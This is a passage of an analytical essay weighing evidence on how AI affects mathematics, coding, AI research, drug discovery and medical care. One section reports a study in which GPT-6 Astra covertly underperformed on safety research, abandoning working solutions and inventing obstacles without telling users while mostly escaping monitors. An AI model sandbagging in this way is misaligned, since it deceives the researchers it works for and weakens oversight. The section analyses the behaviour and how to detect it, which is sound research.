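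The companies duplicate each other's work too. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Counting the theorems AI produces therefore overstates how fast mathematical knowledge grows, at least while people are asking similar systems about the same famous problems.

### Turning old proofs into code

Two other results that autumn involved theorems that people had already proved. In September Anthropic released the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. The agents followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1995 account of Wiles's proof, according to *FLT* (Xena, 2026). Xena is the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician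 who had been formalising a more modern proof.

The company Axiom Math took on a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. A group describes a set of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the original proof that the list of them is complete fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

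Axiom's project also exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, but 34 departures from the record were substantial enough to need resolving. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which Axiom took a different route. A journal referee could hardly have found all of these in 15,000 pages, so checking old work is itself a promising use.

People contributed more here than to the spanning tree result. About a hundred mathematicians had written the original proof over several decades. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and includes the initial plan they gave the agents. It is remarkable that agents could formalize a 15,000-page proof in 24 days, but this shows less about their ability to make discoveries than the Riemann or Hirsch results do, because they worked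 from an existing proof.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics, but warn that rushing it would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. A theorem in Lean is most useful if later work can build on its definitions, and a valid but badly organised proof may be very hard to build on.

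### The remaining work in mathematics

A paper that comes with Lean code may not have a machine-checked proof of its main result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 722 papers in OpenAI's October release of mathematical results, about 45% of them with some Lean code. OpenAI later retracted three of the papers without code because of a sign error. According to a passage from the same post that the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, the code for around 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. A reader who wants certainty still has to compare the Lean statement with the intended theorem, as the Lean community did for the Riemann hypothesis.

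Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. The day after the October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards one of the theorems. She complained that its proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics and that much of it was unclear.

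Proving precisely stated theorems is therefore already a successful first use. If Jones's model is right, the pace of the field will increasingly depend on the other tasks, such as choosing good definitions and explaining results so that people can use them. AI can help with these too, but a kernel cannot check whether an explanation is clear or a question was worth asking.

A more ordinary use that may spread faster is verifying one's own papers. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now do this. Verification fits the conditions for handing over a task unusually well, because the author already knows what each theorem should say, and an error is much easier to fix before publication than afterwards.

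### Passing tests is weaker than a proof

Programmers usually check software by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. This is quick and automatic, but tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try.

Suppose a program has to recognise leap years, and its tests use 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that accepts every year divisible by four passes all three tests but gets 1900 and 2100 wrong. A proof covers every input, which testing can rarely do. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take 585 years.

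The weakness gets worse as problems get harder, because an AI system makes many attempts and stops at one that passes. Suppose that tests accept every correct program but also let through one in 1,000 wrong ones. If 1% of the system's attempts are correct, about 91% of those that pass are correct. With the same tests, if a problem is so hard that only one attempt in 100,000 is correct, about 99% of those that pass are wrong. Harder problems therefore need more reliable checks, which helps to explain why mathematicians trust AI with the Riemann hypothesis while companies still have people review its code.

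Programmers can write formal proofs about software, as with Breitner's verified proof checker. A proof requires an exact statement of what the program should do. That statement is fairly short for a proof checker, but nobody can write one for a pleasant shopping website.

### Trials of developer speed

The best-known controlled trial of AI coding tools found that they slowed developers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks that needed doing, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

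The break-even calculation helps explain the result. These developers knew their projects well, so AI could save them little time. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time reading and correcting the rest. The slowdown is a historical result, since the tools were from early 2025, but the developers' mistaken belief that they had worked faster is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate how much time AI saves them.

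METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

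The follow-up points to a small saving, but both of its confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because some developers refused to join rather than work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined told METR that they had held back tasks for the same reason. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The real saving is 25%, but if the developer holds back all the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show no saving.

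Agents create another difficulty, because a developer can start one and do something else while it runs. The time each task took is then a poor measure of how much work the developer finished in a day.

Anthropic tested a different drawback of AI in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). In the trial, 52 developers completed short tasks with a programming library they did not know. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who had worked without AI. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People need that skill to check an AI's code, so relying on AI while learning could make later oversight worse.

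These trials all used systems older than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and the time saved today could be far larger. To measure it, an employer could choose tasks from the existing backlog, so that developers can't hold any back, and randomly decide each week whether developers use AI. It should also count the time colleagues spend reviewing and repairing the code.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

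AI companies have the strongest reasons to use AI in their own research, and they report heavy use, but the effect on overall progress is less clear. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

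In an interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 29 November 2026). The term here means AI helping to build its successors.

The two statements are compatible because one is about the rate of progress and the other is about its causes. Suppose the index used to rise ten points a year, all through human work. If good ideas have since become harder to find, people alone might now produce six points, with AI supplying the other four. AI would then be a major factor in the gains, even though the index was still rising at the old rate.

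The headline of the interview also refers to faster releases, which are not the same as faster progress. A company that releases four models a year instead of two can make half as much progress with each and the same progress overall. The interview came several weeks after the October report, so Kavukcuoglu may have been thinking of newer work that the report did not cover.

The 88% figure is consistent with either statement because it measures how often people were involved, not how much time they spent. If the other 12% of changes took no human time and the 88% took as long as before, coding would be only 1.14 times as fast. If people also needed half as long for each of the 88%, coding would be 2.3 times as fast. Even that speedup might barely change the index. If coding were 30% of the work of AI research and everything else took as long as before, research as a whole would be 1.2 times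 as fast. Erdil and Barnett's argument that experiments need computing power as well as ideas also suggests that research would speed up less than coding.

The October report deserves more weight on whether progress has accelerated because it rests on a measured trend, although outsiders cannot inspect the index. It does not show that AI contributes little. To measure AI's contribution, Google DeepMind would have to estimate how fast the index would have risen without AI's help, perhaps by giving similar research teams different amounts of access to it. It would also help to know how much capability the lab gets from a fixed amount of computing power, since gains from using more computing power can otherwise be mistaken for better research.

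### When a system does worse work without saying so

Carlsmith argues that safety research has to keep pace with capability research, which means it needs AI's help at least as much. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it will get equal help. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks under different descriptions. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research.

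The model's responses didn't tell users that it was doing less, and OpenAI's monitors mostly didn't detect this. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The gap in Astra grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has not found the exact cause.

The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks. Some safety research looks alarming out of context, such as training a model to evade a monitor in order to build a better one. OpenAI thinks open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks. A refusal would at least have let the researchers explain the purpose, change the task or do it themselves. If a model covertly underperforms instead, they may conclude that the idea doesn't work and abandon a promising line of research.

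The size of the gap affects which work is worth handing over. If checking an attempt takes an eighth as long as doing the work, and the check catches every fault, a system is worth using only if it succeeds more than 12.5% of the time. If the two completion rates count as success rates, Astra would be worth using for the capabilities version of the work but not for the safety version. The same system could therefore speed up the development of more powerful AI while wasting safety researchers' time.

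Lean would only partly solve this problem, because it catches false proofs but can't detect when a system gives up on a theorem it could have proved. A mathematician who gets no proof at least knows that the question is still open, whereas a safety researcher may get a plausible report that a method failed and have no quick way to tell a real failure from a lack of effort.

When the results of a use are hard to check, researchers can mix in tasks whose answers they already know, or follow OpenAI's approach of giving the same work under different descriptions. Both methods need a lot of data. Researchers would need about 490 independent items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 16% by the usual statistical standard. A team that tried a few dozen would probably miss a difference of that size.

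## Laboratory science and drug discovery

Lean can check a proof in minutes, but testing a new leukaemia drug means waiting for cells to grow and then for patients to get better or worse. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the feedback from such tests as sparse, delayed and noisy. Biology is still the use Amodei has most confidence in, so AI's progress there matters a good deal.

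### What AI does in a research cycle

A research cycle starts with a question, such as which existing drugs might treat leukaemia. Researchers form a hypothesis, test it in an experiment, analyse the results and often revise the hypothesis. A treatment that keeps passing these tests goes on to trials in patients. General-purpose AI systems now help with every step, but do very little of the physical work.

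| Step | What general systems do | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Suggest topics and refine a scientist's own idea | Human judgement |
| Hypothesis | Read the literature, then propose and rank explanations | Computing, for hours or days |
| Experiment | Design it; robots carry out some of the simpler ones | Cells, chemical reactions and animals |
| Analysis | Write the code, run the statistics and draft the report | Computing, plus human checking |
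| Clinical trial | Suggest which patients might benefit | Recruiting patients and following their illness |

The clearest speedup has been in analysis. In *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) report that their system, OpenScientist, took minutes to do analyses that they say take people months. In one of five case studies, it built a model that used proteins in the blood to predict how long people would survive. The model also predicted survival in a group whose data the researchers had held back, which is a much better check than judging whether the analysis looks sensible.

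Scientists' use of AI shows the same division. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions in Claude and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, its programming tool, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). Researchers hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks that Anthropic rated least suited to AI, which included most physical work. They also rarely used it to generate ideas or collect data, the two activities that researchers in a survey called most important. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.

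Anthropic's study, whose lead authors include Benjamin Jones, also presents scenarios, not forecasts, of how AI could affect research output. In statistics and computer science, current AI abilities would roughly double output, and automating every non-physical step would raise it by up to 15 or 16 times. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

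### Co-Scientist and the superbugs

The best-known case of AI forming a hypothesis involves Co-Scientist, which Google built from several agents that run on its Gemini language model. One agent proposes hypotheses, and another reviews them as a journal referee would. A third runs a tournament, comparing hypotheses in pairs by simulating a debate about which is better. Others combine and improve the winners, and the cycle repeats. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, like a chess player's, which goes up when it wins.

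Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, ran the system on 203 research goals and found that AI judges rated its answers higher the longer it worked. On 11 of the goals, human experts ranked its answers against those of three ordinary models. They preferred Co-Scientist only slightly, giving it the best average rank, 2.36, when random ranking would give 2.5.

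José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, provided a harder test. He studies cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA in bacterial chromosomes that can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They travel between bacteria in particles that resemble phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium, and a given tail fits only some kinds of bacteria. Penadés wanted to know how cf-PICIs still get into many species. After most of a decade, his team found that cf-PICIs make their own shells but take tails from various phages, and each kind of tail lets them enter more kinds of bacteria.

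In 2024, before his team had published its finding, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, ranked, and the first was the one his team had spent years proving. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), he wondered whether somebody had broken into his computer, and he emailed Google, which confirmed that it had not seen his results.

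Earlier papers already held much of the answer. *Pirating conserved phage mechanisms promotes promiscuous staphylococcal pathogenicity island transfer* (2017) studied related islands of DNA that exploit machinery many phages share. It found nearly identical islands in two species of bacteria, differing in three of 13,847 letters of DNA, and concluded that transfers between species probably happen all the time. In *Hijacking the Hijackers* (2019), Penadés's own group described islands that travel in particles made of phage proteins and cross between genera. A system that had read these papers still had to guess that islands with their own shells use phage tails, and that the tails come from many different phages. That was a real step, but a much smaller one than the headlines suggested.

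There is also some doubt about what the system had read. HEAL Security says the researchers gave it only previously published background, while Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* lists "private documents submitted manually" among the system's sources. Both accounts can be true if the private documents contained nothing new, but it would be good to see them.

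The researchers themselves replied in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025), emphasising that the answer was still unpublished and that the system ranked it first. They also assessed all five explanations and found that some opened new lines of research in their laboratories. This is the stronger part of their reply, because nobody could have leaked ideas that the team had not yet had.

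People also arrive at many good hypotheses by putting published pieces together. CRISPR, Amodei's favourite example, became a tool largely because people saw what an already known mechanism could do. The objection is therefore a good reason to think Co-Scientist is less original than it first appeared, but not to think it is useless. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) suggests making this argument more precise by splitting a proposal into separate claims and checking each one against the literature. Without this breakdown, the false-alarm rate of the researchers' checker rose from 1.5% to 11.8%. Split this way, the tail hypothesis contains a couple of old claims and at least one new one.

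The BBC's headline, *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*, makes a misleading comparison. The scientists' ten years included the experiments that showed the answer was right, whereas Co-Scientist did not prove its answer. It also couldn't have saved the team the whole decade, because the papers from 2017 and 2019 didn't exist when the work began. And we can't judge how often the system is right from a single question, especially one to which the person asking already knew the answer.

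### Drugs tested in cells

Other tests started from hypotheses that nobody had yet checked. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues used Co-Scientist to search 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against 34 kinds of cancer. Oncologists chose five of its 30 highest-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. One was cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that its maker withdrew in 2001 because it could cause severe muscle damage.

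The most potent was binimetinib, a melanoma drug. It had already shown limited benefit in a trial on leukaemia patients who had been through many treatments, so Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. In a later analysis, however, Co-Scientist recommended the drug for frail patients who had already had many treatments. Gottweis and colleagues count this as a success because the drug interacts less with the antifungal medicines such patients often take. That is a sensible reason, but the drug had already shown limited benefit in similar patients.

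The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three candidates to test, and one, a compound called KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar. The non-leukaemia comparison cells required 180 nanomolar, a promising 18-fold margin. But two of the other three leukaemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to work there would harm the comparison cells more than the leukaemia cells.

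The chemist Derek Lowe, who writes a blog for *Science*, disputed the leukaemia work. According to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), he argued that people had contributed much more than the researchers acknowledged, including by framing the problem and choosing the candidates. He also said others had already investigated a pathway that Co-Scientist presented as a new target. If he meant the protein that KIRA6 blocks, the published paper partly supports him, since it reports that others had explored that protein in leukaemia, though not with KIRA6. Co-Scientist rated the idea moderately novel, but a caption in the paper calls the candidate "completely novel".

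A study of liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis, compared AI with an expert more directly. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat fibrosis, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver tissue grown in the laboratory, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's reduced the scarring. This is encouraging, but five drugs is a small sample. If two of the five worked and the drugs had been divided at random, both would have been among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time.

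Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, identified the glaucoma drug ripasudil as a possible treatment for macular degeneration, an eye disease. Retinal cells given the drug cleared away debris at 1.89 times the normal rate. Robin's developers estimate that the system cut the mental work in a cycle of discovery from about 900 hours, roughly half a working year, to less than two hours, as Clinical Laboratory International reports. That would be a large saving, even though the laboratory work took as long as ever.

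Most of these hypotheses have the form "this drug will work for that disease", according to Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026). The system picks from a long list of drugs, most of them already tested for safety, and a cell experiment can test its choice fairly quickly. Success at this task is weaker evidence of how well such systems would do on diseases that no existing drug helps.

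### Credit that belongs to specialised systems

The most impressive results of AI in biology came from specialised systems, though people often cite them as evidence of what general systems can do. The usual example is AlphaFold. Griffin and colleagues note that its database offers 200 million predicted protein structures free, whereas finding one structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000. A related system, AlphaMissense, sorted 89% of the 71 million possible single-letter changes to human proteins into likely harmful and likely benign, so researchers can test the likely harmful ones first. Both systems were built to make specific predictions about proteins and could not have come up with Penadés's hypothesis.

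The same is true of rentosertib, the AI-designed drug that people mention most often. The company Insilico Medicine used specialised models to choose the target protein and design the molecule. In a phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 people with a fatal lung-scarring disease took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air people could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and a trial of this kind mainly tests safety. The trial is good evidence that specialised models can help produce a drug worth testing further, but it isn't evidence about chatbots or agents.

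| Result | System | Type | Furthest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | AlphaFold | Specialised | Comparison with experimental structures |
| Rentosertib | Insilico's design models | Specialised | Phase 2a trial in patients |
| Spread of cf-PICIs | Co-Scientist | General | Matched a separate laboratory study |
| Leukaemia drugs | Co-Scientist | General | Cell lines |
| Liver fibrosis drugs | Co-Scientist | General | Laboratory-grown liver tissue |
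| Ripasudil for eye disease | Robin | General model with biology tools | Retinal cells |

Specialised systems have also produced results of little relevance. Google DeepMind's GNoME, which predicts stable crystals, listed 2.2 million possible new materials. Cheetham, a critic who examined a small part of the list with colleagues, told 404 Media that most of the entries might be credible but were simple variations on known materials, with no demonstrated use. Google DeepMind said it stood by all the claims in its paper. The two sides are partly talking about different things, because a correct prediction can still be useless to a chemist.

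General systems have a wider market than specialised ones. Fengli Xu of Tsinghua University told ScienceNews.dk (*Using AI gives researchers a career boost*) that he sometimes asks lecture audiences whether AlphaFold would help their research, and few people raise a hand. When he offers them a junior PhD student instead, 80 to 90% do. The two kinds of system also work together. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the system can use AlphaFold as a tool, a feature the company is testing with selected researchers. Tian, Bileschi and colleagues (2026), in *Google Antigravity*, describe a general agent that finds, evaluates and ranks candidate antimicrobial peptides (short proteins that may kill bacteria) within hours. As such combinations spread, it will get harder to tell which part produced a result. One fair method would be to compare scientists' results using the specialised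 tools with and without the general agent.

### More ideas than anyone can test

If AI makes hypotheses easier to produce but testing stays slow, untested ideas should pile up, and many scientists report that this is happening. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

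In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking AI's output. If the seven hours saved don't already account for checking, someone in that group keeps less than five and a quarter. Hall also notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. METR's programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so any self-reported saving may be unreliable.

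A growing backlog doesn't prove that the new ideas are good, either. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says the study did not measure the hypotheses' quality, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half of the respondents also said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

The effect on discoveries is easy to work out for a single laboratory:

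discoveries per year = tests per year × share of tests that succeed

A laboratory that tests 20 hypotheses a year and finds that one in ten is right makes two discoveries a year. If AI gives it ten times as many ideas, it will still make two, because it can still test only 20. If AI also ranks the ideas well enough to double the success rate, the laboratory will make four. For a busy laboratory, an AI system that ranks ideas well is therefore more useful than one that only generates many, and the tournament Co-Scientist uses to rank hypotheses matters more than the number it can generate.

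The other way to make more discoveries is to run more tests, which automated laboratories are built to do. In one project, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments on making proteins outside living cells, and robots at the company Ginkgo Bioworks carried them out. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* explains that the target was a jellyfish protein whose green glow gives a quick, unambiguous signal. A task this easy to check also fits Wei's verifier's law. In Philadelphia, a robot the size of a microwave builds possible antibiotics that existed only as computer code a week before, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *Harnessing AI to Revolutionize Antibiotic Discovery* (2025).

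Most experiments are less suited to automation. James Zou of Stanford told Hall that automation still works mainly for some kinds of chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate. Google DeepMind concedes that automated laboratories are expensive and at an early stage. Robots can run more tests at once, but if each experiment takes six weeks and depends on the previous result, a series of eight will take 48 weeks however many robots the laboratory owns.

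### How to tell whether medicine is speeding up

In OpenAI's survey, 98% of the scientists who responded thought that AI would bring discoveries in their field sooner. But they were answering a hypothetical question about a discovery that would take ten years without AI, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out. The 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which reported that AI had greatly increased discoveries at a materials laboratory, is no longer reliable evidence. MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the research, according to an editor's note on Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

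Phase 2 trial results would be a more informative measure of AI's value in drug discovery than the figures companies often report, such as how many AI-designed drugs are in trials or how quickly they got from an idea to a candidate molecule. Those drugs may still fail, so neither figure shows that patients will get treatments sooner. Phase 2 is the stage at which a drug first has to show that it works in patients. If AI picks better targets and molecules, its drugs should pass this stage more often than other drugs for the same diseases that entered trials in the same years.

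Proving that AI improves drug discovery will take years. Suppose one drug in ten that enters trials normally reaches approval, and AI doubles that to one in five. Researchers would need the final outcomes of nearly 90 AI-designed drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A drug that a company designs in 2026 and tests for ten years will not reach approval until 2036, so a lack of approvals today is weak evidence about how well current systems find drugs.

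The size of the benefit could provide an earlier signal. A trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients. If better drugs are speeding up their own trials, as Amodei hopes, the time from the first patient's dose to approval should fall without any loosening of the rules. But regulators can also shorten that time, even if the drugs are no better, by accepting a change in a blood test instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer.

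Laboratories could find out much sooner whether AI's hypotheses succeed more often than human experts'. They could collect suggestions from both, test them without telling the testers which are which, and count how many of each succeed. If 30% of the experts' ideas and 60% of the AI's worked, testing about 42 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Peltz's comparison tested two human suggestions and three from AI.

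## Medical care, teaching and physical work

Mistakes in medicine, teaching and physical work affect patients, pupils and bystanders, who usually can't check what the system is doing. A laboratory that tests a bad hypothesis loses a few weeks, but in these fields L in the break-even sum can be enormous, and it falls on somebody other than the employer. Exam scores are weak evidence for these uses because exams don't involve the people whom mistakes would affect.

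### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence for a risky use comes in roughly five steps, each slower and more expensive than the last, much as it does for a new drug.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | The system has the knowledge | How people will use it |
| Simulated cases | It can handle a whole consultation or lesson | Real people's vagueness, worry and haste |
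| Supervised use | It works with real people while an expert watches | Whether they do better than they would without it |
| Randomised trial | Whether people do better with it | Rare harms and slow effects |
| Outcomes at scale | How often serious harm happens | What would have happened otherwise, unless there is a fair comparison |

The early steps are useful as filters, since a system that fails an exam on asthma shouldn't advise people with asthma. But passing one step doesn't reliably predict success at the next. For example, Google's *AMIE for disease management in Nature* reports that the company's medical conversation system, AMIE, matched 21 primary care doctors at managing illness. The patients were actors, so the result was a good reason to try AMIE in a clinic but couldn't show what would happen there.

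### What a chatbot knows and what its users learn

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how much of a chatbot's knowledge reaches the person using it. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain written descriptions of medical problems to imagine having at home, and asked them to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person either to use one of three chatbots or to use whatever they normally would, which for most meant a web search or their own knowledge.

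Given the descriptions directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the odds of naming one were about 1.8 times higher for people without chatbots than for those with them. The chatbots alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time, while their users were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without chatbots.

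In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, a loss of roughly 26 percentage points, because they didn't get, or misread, the information they needed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and in only seven of those did the user add symptoms later. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the user's answer. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and users had to choose between them. Of the conditions users listed in their answers, 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better at choosing than chance.

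The chatbots themselves caused some of the failures. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, but the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and current ones would probably do better. Bean and colleagues also found that the models' scores on exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with their users' results, and this finding is likely to last longer. When they replaced the human participants with AI-simulated ones, the scores were better but only weakly predicted the real results.

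Part of the gap comes from who leads the conversation. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom checker, all built on the same Google model. One version let the user lead, as an ordinary chatbot does, while the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Those four were about 28% more accurate on average. Using doctors' standard questions worked about as well as letting the model choose its own. This is encouraging because developers can close part of the gap without a more knowledgeable model.

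The symptom checker's lists also contained the right diagnosis more often than lists by clinicians who read the same conversations. But Breda and Sunshine (2026) point out in *SymptomAI*, a summary of the study, that the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions or see the patient. The comparison covers 517 people who had seen a clinician and reported the diagnosis, and it ends at the diagnosis. Bean's participants lost at least as much accuracy after that point as before it, when they had to decide which suggestions to believe.

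The same issue came up with ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, which researchers tested on written cases. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that in one asthma case the chatbot recognised early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting. OpenAI objected that it designed the product for people to ask follow-up questions and give more context, not to get a single reply to a scenario (Advisory Board, 2026). This criticism of the test is fair, because Breda's results suggest that more context makes the answers more accurate. But Bean's participants could also talk to the chatbot for as long as they liked, and they still did poorly. OpenAI's objection is therefore a good reason to run a trial with real users, but it doesn't show that the trial would go well.

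### Trials in clinics

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) later tested AMIE with real patients. AMIE interviewed 100 people before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic, while a doctor watched each conversation live. The doctors never had to stop a conversation, but they interjected three times, once because AMIE had treated a past operation as upcoming. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of the patients, and its first choice was right for 56%.

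Reviewers who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its plans as safe as the clinic's, but less practical and less cost-effective. Other language models may have the same cost problem. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the ones physicians chose. A cautious system can score very well on accuracy and still send far too many people for scans.

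The Boston study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off. A trial in Kenya was designed to test this. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see patients on their own. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read an officer's notes during the visit and warn of possible mistakes. An earlier study of 39,849 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

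Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool's effect on patients in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and had experts judge whether treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

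After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures can show opposite effects because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other. The tool may help, but probably not by much.

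Experts reviewing the officers' notes were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI, but patients did no better. One reason is that 98% of patients had no treatment failure anyway. The trial had about 4,700 patients in each group. If the tool had prevented 16% of failures, in line with the earlier study's fall in diagnostic errors, a trial would have needed about 28,000 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and more because patients shared officers.

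The other reason is that officers, like Bean's volunteers, often didn't use the right answer when they had it, even though they were trained. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 71.6%.

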